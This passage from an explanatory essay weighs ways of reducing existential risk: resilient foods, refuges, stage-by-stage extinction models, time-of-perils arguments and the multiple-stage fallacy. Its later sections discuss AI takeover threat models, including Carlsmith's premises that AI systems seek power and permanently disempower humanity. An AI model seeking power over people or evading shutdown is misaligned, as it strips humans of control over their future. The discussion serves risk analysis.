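| Share of that loss the research would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of losing a tenth of the harvest | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shock | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the research would prevent | 30% | 30% |
| Years for which the research stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

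Multiplying the averages for nuclear war gives a benefit of about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential in the survey version and 0.5% in Sandberg's. For the smaller shocks, the benefits are about 2.3% and 0.006%, a nearly 400-fold difference. Whether the foods' second use matters depends on how often a bad harvest would permanently damage civilisation.

Denkenberger and colleagues assume that doubling all AI safety research would avert about 3% of AI catastrophes, and that supporting one more researcher for a whole career costs $6 million. On these assumptions, the next dollar does on average 400 times as much good when spent on foods as on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times as much in Sandberg's. They estimate a 98% probability that foods are the better use of that dollar in the survey version, and 99% in Sandberg's. For the 100-millionth dollar, the probabilities fall to 84%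 and 93%.

The large advantage for the next dollar depends on assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then help as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Among the other inputs, the survey version is most sensitive to the damage from smaller shocks, and Sandberg's to the chance of nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's, to reverse the result for the next dollar.

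That test covers only errors within the chosen ranges. Only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey replied, and two of those eight had co-written the study. Most of the study's authors belonged to an organisation that promotes resilient foods. The AI inputs date from 2022 and may no longer hold.

In The Unjournal's 2023 evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, one reviewer thought it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and pointed out that people would still have to distribute the food afterwards. The reviewer also doubted that the first dollars spent are worth the most, since half-finished research might feed nobody. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had raised it. They defended the value of early spending,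 arguing that cheap initial research makes later success more likely.

The reviewer also objected to the comparison itself. A mediocre case for foods could look excellent beside a poor estimate for AI safety, so the reviewer wanted a comparison with doing nothing.

The submarine proposal allows a different comparison because it addresses the same war at an earlier stage. If moving both countries' submarines cut a 0.8% yearly risk by two-thirds, it would save about 0.2% of humanity's long-term potential each year on the survey's estimate of the damage, or 0.04% on Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues put the benefit of having the foods ready a year sooner at 0.2% and 0.008% respectively. Prevention therefore does about as well as the foods on the first estimate and several times better on the second. But this leaves out the cost of moving the submarines and any added danger of surprise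 attack. Moving them would also require two governments to agree, while a charity can pay for food research without their agreement.

### The dispute over refuges

Refuges could in principle protect against even more risks than resilient foods. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014), Karim Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people always living in them. Jebari's argument comes from safety engineering, where a physical barrier can prevent total failure in many situations, including some that nobody foresaw. Other supporters of refuges suggest that 100 people could be enough, and point out that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas.

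Beckstead agrees that refuges could be very valuable to future generations, even though they would save few lives for their cost. But a refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that survivors elsewhere could not. Beckstead finds few catastrophes that fit:

- A hostile AI would probably find and destroy the refuge.
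- Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave far too many survivors for a refuge to matter.
- If the environment were damaged for a very long time, the people inside would eventually face the same problem as everyone else.
- After a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, many people would survive at first and then face a food crisis, in which a refuge would add little to the world's food, skills or population.

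The main exceptions are a disease designed to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lasting radioactivity. Even then, people in a refuge would have to outlast groups that are already well protected. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014. Each typically carried more than 100 people and could stay underwater for over 90 days. There are also more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who can live without modern technology.

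Any sensible estimate of e already accounts for these groups. A disease that kills everyone must have reached the submarines and the isolated peoples, so it is more likely to reach a new refuge too. In the invented example, suppose a refuge would save humanity in one in ten of the pandemics that would otherwise kill everyone, and would make no difference after a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. It would then lower the total risk by 5% instead of 50%, and the laboratory programme would be five times as effective as the refuge.

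This doesn't fully answer Jebari, because Beckstead considers only known catastrophes, one at a time. A refuge might help against a danger nobody has thought of, or against two disasters in succession. Beckstead also thinks the isolation and coordination of refuges could offer something existing shelters don't. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more optimistic, provided that designers can solve problems such as making food and removing waste heat underground. Converting existing nuclear submarines is a cheaper possibility. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list it among the most cost-effective options.

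### Saving lives or averting extinction

Another objection to refuges, and to resilience generally, is that most people also want to prevent disasters that fall short of extinction. Prevention and response help with those disasters much more often than resilience does, because few catastrophes reach the last stage.

Suppose the invented pandemic kills 1 million people if it stays local, 1 billion if it becomes global and all 8 billion if it causes extinction. The expected number of deaths is then about 27 million. The table compares the effects of halving each factor.

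| Factor halved | Cut in the chance of extinction | Cut in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| c (starts) | 50% | 50% |
| g (becomes global) | 50% | 50% |
| e (kills everyone) | 50% | 13% |

Halving e saves fewer lives because a billion people still die in the cases where humanity survives. Someone who only wants to save as many present lives as possible should therefore prefer a programme that halves c to one that halves e, unless the first costs nearly four times as much.

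Cotton-Barratt replies that the 2020 paper was explicitly about extinction. He agrees that society should put relatively more into response, and especially prevention, than the paper implies, since these also serve other values. One critic wanted to include long-term effects by giving extra weight to lives saved in catastrophes that kill a larger share of the population. Cotton-Barratt considers this a strangely indirect way to model extinction risk.

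Caring about future generations narrows the gap between the two aims but may not close it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) points out that a catastrophe can also do permanent damage if there are survivors but they never fully recover. If incomplete recovery is common, preventing a pandemic protects the long-term future even when the disease would not have killed everyone.

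## Dividing the future into periods of time

The factors c, g and e divide a path to extinction by cause. An analyst can also divide the future into centuries and give each its own risk. The analyst needs this second division to work out how much a safer century is worth, because that depends on the risk in every later century. It doesn't help with choosing where on a path to intervene.

### Risk per century

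The risk for a century is the probability that humanity goes extinct during it, given that people are still alive when it begins. If successive centuries have risks r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance of surviving the first n of them is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

By the chain rule, the probability of surviving several periods is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, given survival through the earlier ones. If extinction risk is a constant 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 33% chance of surviving five and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

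A causal path leads to extinction only if every stage happens, so halving the probability of any one stage halves the risk from that path. When the future is divided into periods, humanity has to survive every one, so their risks combine like those from separate causes, and halving the larger risk lowers the total more.

The two divisions can be combined. Each century's risk comes from all the paths that could end in that century, and c, g and e may change from one century to the next. New laboratory rules might lower c for a few decades, while a durable treaty might lower it for much longer.

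### States and transitions

A state risk is one that humanity runs by staying in a certain condition. For example, the longer humanity goes without being able to deflect large asteroids, the greater the chance that one will hit the Earth during that time. A transition risk, or step risk, comes with a single change, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

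Suppose a nuclear standoff carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That adds up to about 5% over 50 years and almost 10% over 100. Suppose also that a new technology carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction, whenever people introduce it. Waiting ten years to introduce it adds about one percentage point of risk from the standoff, so the delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the technology's risk from 5% to below about 4%.

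Protection against a state risk is therefore more valuable the sooner it starts. Safety from a transition risk depends on how well prepared people are when the change comes. In an interview with Toby Ord, Andy Fitch says that state risks need a response as fast as possible and that transition risks need sustainable management.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the distinction to ask whether delaying superintelligent AI would make people safer. McAleese guesses that such an AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, or about 0.0001% a year. If only natural risks are counted, a year of delay therefore removes far more risk than it adds.

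Human-made risks also accumulate during a delay, and a well-designed superintelligence might have prevented them. Given McAleese's guess about safety research, delay would do more harm than good if these other risks exceeded about 1% a year. For nuclear war, Denkenberger and colleagues used survey inputs of a 0.6% yearly chance and a 42% loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens. Multiplied together, these give an expected loss of about 0.25% a year, a quarter of the threshold. McAleese has very little evidence for the guess about safety research, so the threshold is uncertain too.

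### What one safer century is worth

It seems obvious that reducing extinction risk matters more when the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this is often false. His argument starts from a simple model, which he attributes to Ord, with three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

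v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk, lowering it from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

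(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If r is 20%, halving it saves humanity in 10% of cases, and the future saved is worth 5v. If r is 2%, halving it saves humanity in only 1% of cases, but the future saved is worth 50v. The gain is 0.5v either way, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also means that humanity, if saved, will probably not last as long.

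If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a high risk makes it less valuable. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%.

Half a century of human life is still an enormous gain. Thorstad disputes the stronger view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. In the simple model, removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today.

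Reducing risk this century is worth much more if later centuries are safer. Suppose each century survived has value v, and the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Surviving this century is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the gain is 100v, compared with 0.5v if the risk stayed at 20% in every century. The gain also depends on how high the risk is today. If this century's risk were 2%, halving it would gain only 10v.

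This is a simple version of the time of perils hypothesis, on which extinction risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, Thorstad shows that the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

where S is the value of the future once the risk has fallen. The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. It shrinks quickly as N grows, because people who survive this century still have to survive the other dangerous ones.

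The table shows the gain from halving this century's risk when r is 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year, will almost certainly die before then, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

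When a dangerous period starts can matter much less than how long it lasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that many people will become able to engineer biological weapons. Even if the danger is as high as specialists' forecasts imply, science is worth only about 5% less if the danger starts immediately than if it starts in 15 years.

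Thorstad also considers ways of raising the gain without a time of perils. If the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, halving this century's risk is worth 2.5v at a 20% risk and 25v at 2%. If one action could halve the risk in every future century, it would be worth 5v at a 20% risk. Both changes raise the gain, but they raise it most when the risk is already low. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to actions whose effects last for different lengths of time.

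How risk changes after this century also affects the choice between stages. Most of the value of refuges and other forms of resilience comes from keeping humanity going, which is worth 5v if the risk stays at 20% and 1,000v if it falls to 0.1% after this century. Someone who expects the risk to stay high therefore has more reason to favour prevention and response, which save more lives.

### Will the risk fall?

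Ord believes that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, a view he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. He hopes that humanity will mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity, and will then act to keep itself safe. Thorstad finds that this account lacks detail. He points out that at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people. A world government would therefore be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government, and so would have less than seven times as much reason to reduce the risk, whereas a fall from 20% to 0.1% is 200-fold. The comparison is loose, though, because risk need not fall in proportion to the reasons for reducing it.

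Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad considers among the best available. As societies become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under certain assumptions, risk rises at first, then falls towards zero, as some economists expect pollution to do in a growing economy.

Thorstad has several doubts about this model. Aschenbrenner ties risk to consumption, but most people who think the risk is high worry about technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also describes how a society should spend its money, but real countries tend to spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

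Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, and natural risks are a tiny part of that total. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia, and the gain in the table has mostly disappeared by then.

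Thorstad sets aside, as too complicated for one paper, the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence with good goals would do this. The omission is serious because, for people who think AI is the largest risk, the same transition would bring most of the danger and then remove it. More generally, if today's risk comes mainly from transitions, it should fall once they are over, but nobody knows how many more there will be. Thorstad's underlying worry is that if new technology makes this century dangerous, later technology could easily make later centuries worse.

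The recent debate is about how likely the time of perils hypothesis has to be for the stakes to be high. Yetter-Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that even a 1% chance is enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.5v, or about 1.5v, which is three times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the risk might instead fall to 0.01%, the gain is about 10.5v. The gain can therefore be large even if the hypothesis is probably false.

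In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) replies that nobody has justified the 1% probability. The versions of the hypothesis that make the future extremely valuable claim that risk is high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years without exception. He sees no reason to start from 1% for all of these claims together. He says anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He also warns against assigning 1% to one claim after another. In the example above, a second independent claim with a 1% probability would cut the 1v that comes from the time of perils to 0.01v.

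In a comment on that reply, Yetter-Chappell says that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the original paper had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive, not negligible. Yetter-Chappell also finds the carols far less credible than a time of perils.

Yetter-Chappell's logic seems right, but it doesn't settle how likely a large fall in risk is. A larger fall would make reducing today's risk more valuable, but it is also harder to believe. If risk fell to one in a million per century, halving today's risk would be worth 100,000v, so even a one in 100,000 chance of that fall would add 1v. The same chance of a fall to 0.1% would add only 0.001v. The disagreement is about whether the probability shrinks faster than the value grows as the fall gets larger.

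A reader of Yetter-Chappell's post suggested that the risk need not fall suddenly. Suppose it is 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third and 1/N in the Nth. If humanity survives the first century, its chance of surviving through the Nth is 1/N. The expected number of centuries then grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 17 over a billion years. This gradual decline makes the future enormously valuable only if later centuries are worth much more than earlier ones or if the future is far longer than a billion years.

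### Which futures become likelier

In all these calculations, a world that narrowly avoids extinction has the same prospects as any other world that survives the century. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* challenges this. The post argues that lowering extinction risk mainly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as, in an extreme case, one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. It argues that the chance of an astronomically valuable future hardly changes, and compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars.

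Suppose again that halving a 20% risk saves humanity in 10% of cases, and that later risk in most surviving worlds is 0.1% per century. If the rescued worlds also face a 0.1% risk, the gain is 100v. If they instead face a 20% risk in every later century, survival is worth only 5v in each, and the gain is back to 0.5v. If the risk falls to 0.1% in one in ten of them and stays at 20% in the rest, the gain is about 10v.

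The objection's strength probably depends on the danger. A world that deflects an asteroid is much like one that no asteroid threatened, so there is little reason to expect it to end soon. But a world that barely avoids a nuclear war still has the weapons and the hostile governments, and may well have another crisis. The objection is therefore stronger for state risks that an action only postpones than for transitions that happen once.

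The post's calculation adds little to this argument. Its example assumes that an action's effect on the probability of a future shrinks exponentially with that future's value, which makes the effect on the most valuable futures practically zero. But the post is right that people who claim astronomical benefits for an action rarely offer evidence that its effect will last.

### When to do the work

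The year when a risk is highest is not necessarily the best year to work on it. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) lists several ways the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done.

One reason to wait is that people foresee distant threats poorly, so early research may address the wrong danger or a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thinks that early research on a specific threat could therefore have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

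Other considerations favour starting early. Changing direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Training is useful for more years if it comes sooner. Work that attracts money and people can grow, and Ord thinks that one early hour of building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end can't fully make up for lost time.

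Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and growing, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. In a survey at the time, experts' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The advice depends heavily on having decades to prepare, and Ord might advise someone differently if they expect most of the risk within a few years.

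Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, makes a case for dealing with early risks first. Many people will have had time to work on a danger that comes late, but only people working now can help with one that comes soon, so each of them does a larger share of the work. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

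He applied this to AI safety, comparing work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on early arrival looked about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less likely.

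A second model assumes that work attracts more work and that both fields keep growing exponentially. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done, rather than on total future effort. The median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models.

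The inputs are very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The inputs are also more than a decade old. If early arrival were now as likely as late arrival and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both favouring work on early arrival. But far more people now work on AI safety, so the other inputs have changed too.

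### Weighting periods by their decisions

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates for transformative AI rather than a single date. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Substack of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, goes further and proposes weighting each period by how important its decisions are and how much a person could influence them. The importance of a period's decisions can be quite different from its level of risk, since a decision in 2030 about whether to build an asteroid defence could determine what happens in 2090.

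The post's example is someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year of work until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, and only work before then counted, the two options would be equally good. Without the degree they would work for seven years, and with it they would work for five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven years without it.

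The post then divides the future mostly into four-year periods. It uses rough figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the share of important decisions made in each: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Without the degree, the person contributes to decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by the end of 2036. With the degree, they miss the first 15 points but the remaining 45 are multiplied by 1.4, which gives 63 and makes the degree slightly better.

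Finally, the post adjusts for leverage, or how much a given amount of work can achieve in each period. It assumes that work before 2029 achieves three times as much as work in 2029–2036, because fewer people will be involved and it will be clearer which companies and politicians matter. Work after 2036 achieves a third as much, but the degree doesn't affect work in that period.

| Period | Importance | Leverage | Without the degree | With the degree |
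|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total to 2036 | 60 | | 90 | 63 |

Starting work immediately now wins by a wide margin. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to catch up.

The factor of three is a weak point because it comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post, it could be completely wrong. It doesn't need to be accurate, though, because with the other numbers unchanged, skipping the degree is better whenever early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work.

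Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early work has even that advantage. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If automation comes early, fewer people will be working on the problem, but they will also have less time to raise money, train researchers and understand what is happening. Forethought estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. It also estimates that the 2035 future is worth 55% to 90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045.

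If the factor of three covers only how much risk a person can remove, and Forethought's estimate for 2035 applies to the later periods, the early advantage falls to between 2 and 2.3. That is still well above 1.2, so this student should probably start work. Forethought likewise suggests that experienced researchers who can begin immediately should focus on early arrival. For donors, it favours arrival around 2035, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it favours arrival after ten years or more.

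## The objection that multiplying stages gives the wrong probability

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. In a passage that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprinted, he explained that 2% follows from a 50% chance at each stage, since six such chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6%.

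By late March 2016 Trump had survived four stages. A 50% chance of surviving each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put his chance at 75%, and he went on to win.

Critics use this forecast as the standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of making an outcome look improbable by listing many steps and multiplying their moderate probabilities. An analyst who multiplies c, g and e could be making the same error.

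Silver had abandoned the 50% figures well before March. Fortune (2016) reports that he gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January. No state had voted yet, so at least four stages remained, and a 50% chance at each would have given Trump about 6% at most. After the nomination, Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable (quoted in the MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016).

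Nate Silver mainly blamed himself for relying on educated guesses instead of a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He also said that one event is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. That is fair, since things with a 2% chance do happen, but Trump's win was six times as likely on a forecast of 12% as on one of 2%.

### How the product goes wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and named the fallacy, lists three errors behind it. Kaufman quotes the list and replies to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

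The most important error is failing to condition on surviving the earlier stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 90% chance that Trump was a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and a 10% chance that he was a strong one, with a 90% chance of surviving each. His chance of surviving the first stage was then 45%. Using 45% for every stage gives a 0.8% chance of surviving all six, but the correct figure is 5.7%. Surviving four stages would have raised the probability that he was strong from 10% to 74%, and his chance of surviving both of the last two would then have been 64%.

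Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still tend not to adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. The adjustment can also go downwards. For example, a serious accident with an AI system might lead governments to impose controls that make a worse one less likely.

Another error is to ignore alternative routes, which makes the total too low. Yudkowsky doesn't think this played much part in Silver's mistake.

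The remaining error is avoiding extreme probabilities. Many people feel overconfident saying 97%, so they say 80%, and with enough stages the product falls towards zero. Someone who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to list more stages.

### Whether the method is to blame

Yudkowsky advises people not to reason this way at all, but the three errors he identifies don't justify going that far. The chain rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, either at least one of the conditional probabilities is wrong or the outcome doesn't require every stage. Someone who guesses the total directly can make the same mistakes, and those mistakes will be harder for others to find.

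Yudkowsky singled out Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Kaufman replies that he did condition each stage on the earlier ones. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, which he put below 0.1%. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admits that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, a mistake he later corrected.

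Kaufman also points out that businesses routinely use the method. If 20% of a website's visitors look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, then 1% of visitors buy it. He says such estimates do much better than a single guess. But a business can check each step against its own records, and nobody can do that for the last stages of extinction. The example shows that multiplication works with good inputs, which the critics don't really dispute.

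A more recent exchange is about whether it is enough to say that the probabilities are conditional. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI about superintelligent AI. The blogger listed five ways for humanity to escape:

- Nobody ever builds such an AI (10%).
- Ordinary training makes it safe (70%).
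- Better methods make it safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%).
- People notice the danger and shut it down (60%).
- The AI isn't able to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger says each figure assumes the earlier escapes have failed.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that saying so doesn't make it true. He also thinks the list leaves out routes such as people gradually losing power to AI systems, and deliberate misuse, to which the blogger separately gives 8%. Changing two of the numbers shows how much the first objection could matter. A world in which ordinary training has failed may be one where the problem is unusually hard, so better methods might have only a 40% chance of working there, and people only a 30% chance of shutting the AI down. The total would then rise from 2.6% to 9%.

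### Errors in both directions

Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers the estimates for nearly certain stages but raises them for very unlikely ones, so it doesn't always make the total too low.

| True probabilities | Stated probabilities | True total | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages at 95% | Six stages at 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 95%, 95% and 2% | 80%, 80% and 10% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

In the second row, the analyst is too cautious about all three stages, yet the total is more than three times too high because the fivefold overestimate at the 2% stage outweighs the other two errors. Extinction paths may often follow this pattern, because most global catastrophes would leave survivors.

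Listing stages of survival can also make a disaster look too likely. In Harms's example, someone argues that humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and puts the chance of surviving each year at 99% because that sounds modest. The chance of surviving all hundred is then 37%, so the argument implies a 63% chance of disaster. Nothing about any particular year justifies the 99%. With 99.9% instead, the chance of disaster would be 10%.

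"Or" arguments have the opposite weakness to Silver's. Suppose an outcome has ten routes that can't happen together, each with a true probability of 1%. Someone who estimates 5% for each will get 50% instead of 10%. People rarely write this sum down. More often they say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the listener to conclude that it is likely.

### Carlsmith's six premises

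The best-known test case is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, and all of them refer to the period up to 2070.

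1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do most jobs as well.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
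4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. For this to happen, people must have failed to respond well enough to earlier warnings.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss is an existential catastrophe. It might not be if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

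The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He anticipated much of the criticism, warning that people may not adjust enough for the earlier premises and that adding premises may push the total down. He also calls his estimate a lower bound, because an AI takeover could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

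Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that the format produced Carlsmith's answer of 5%. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say something like 50% for each premise. Multiplying those gives 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three, and Carlsmith's answer lies between them.

Carlsmith had also written a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't determine his answer, because he already had the six-premise result in mind and tried to keep the versions consistent. Soares tried the same comparison on his own views and, although he was watching for an effect from the number of premises, got 77% with three and 69% with six.

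In reply, Carlsmith argues that some claims do have many parts. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny. He thinks the skill is in using as many stages as the claim has. In his view, an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least two, because someone must build the AI and it must then cause the catastrophe.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

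The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters the same questions. The table shows their median answers from May 2023. The last two columns show how much the total risk would fall if some effort halved the odds of a given premise. Cotton-Barratt favours this assumption about effort.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Cut in risk, Carlsmith | Cut in risk, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
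| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 26% | 17% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 17% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 38% | 30% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 26% | 43% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 38% | 49% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5% | 38% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises. Multiplying the first four probabilities gives similar chances of a trillion-dollar failure, 10% on their figures and 14% on his. They disagree much more about whether such a failure would lead to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities for the last two premises imply a 38% chance that it would, while the superforecasters' imply 2%.

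Research on whether people could contain a serious AI failure would therefore do more to settle this dispute than another forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The final premise is harder to settle with evidence because it is partly about ethics. Carlsmith gives this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters on it.

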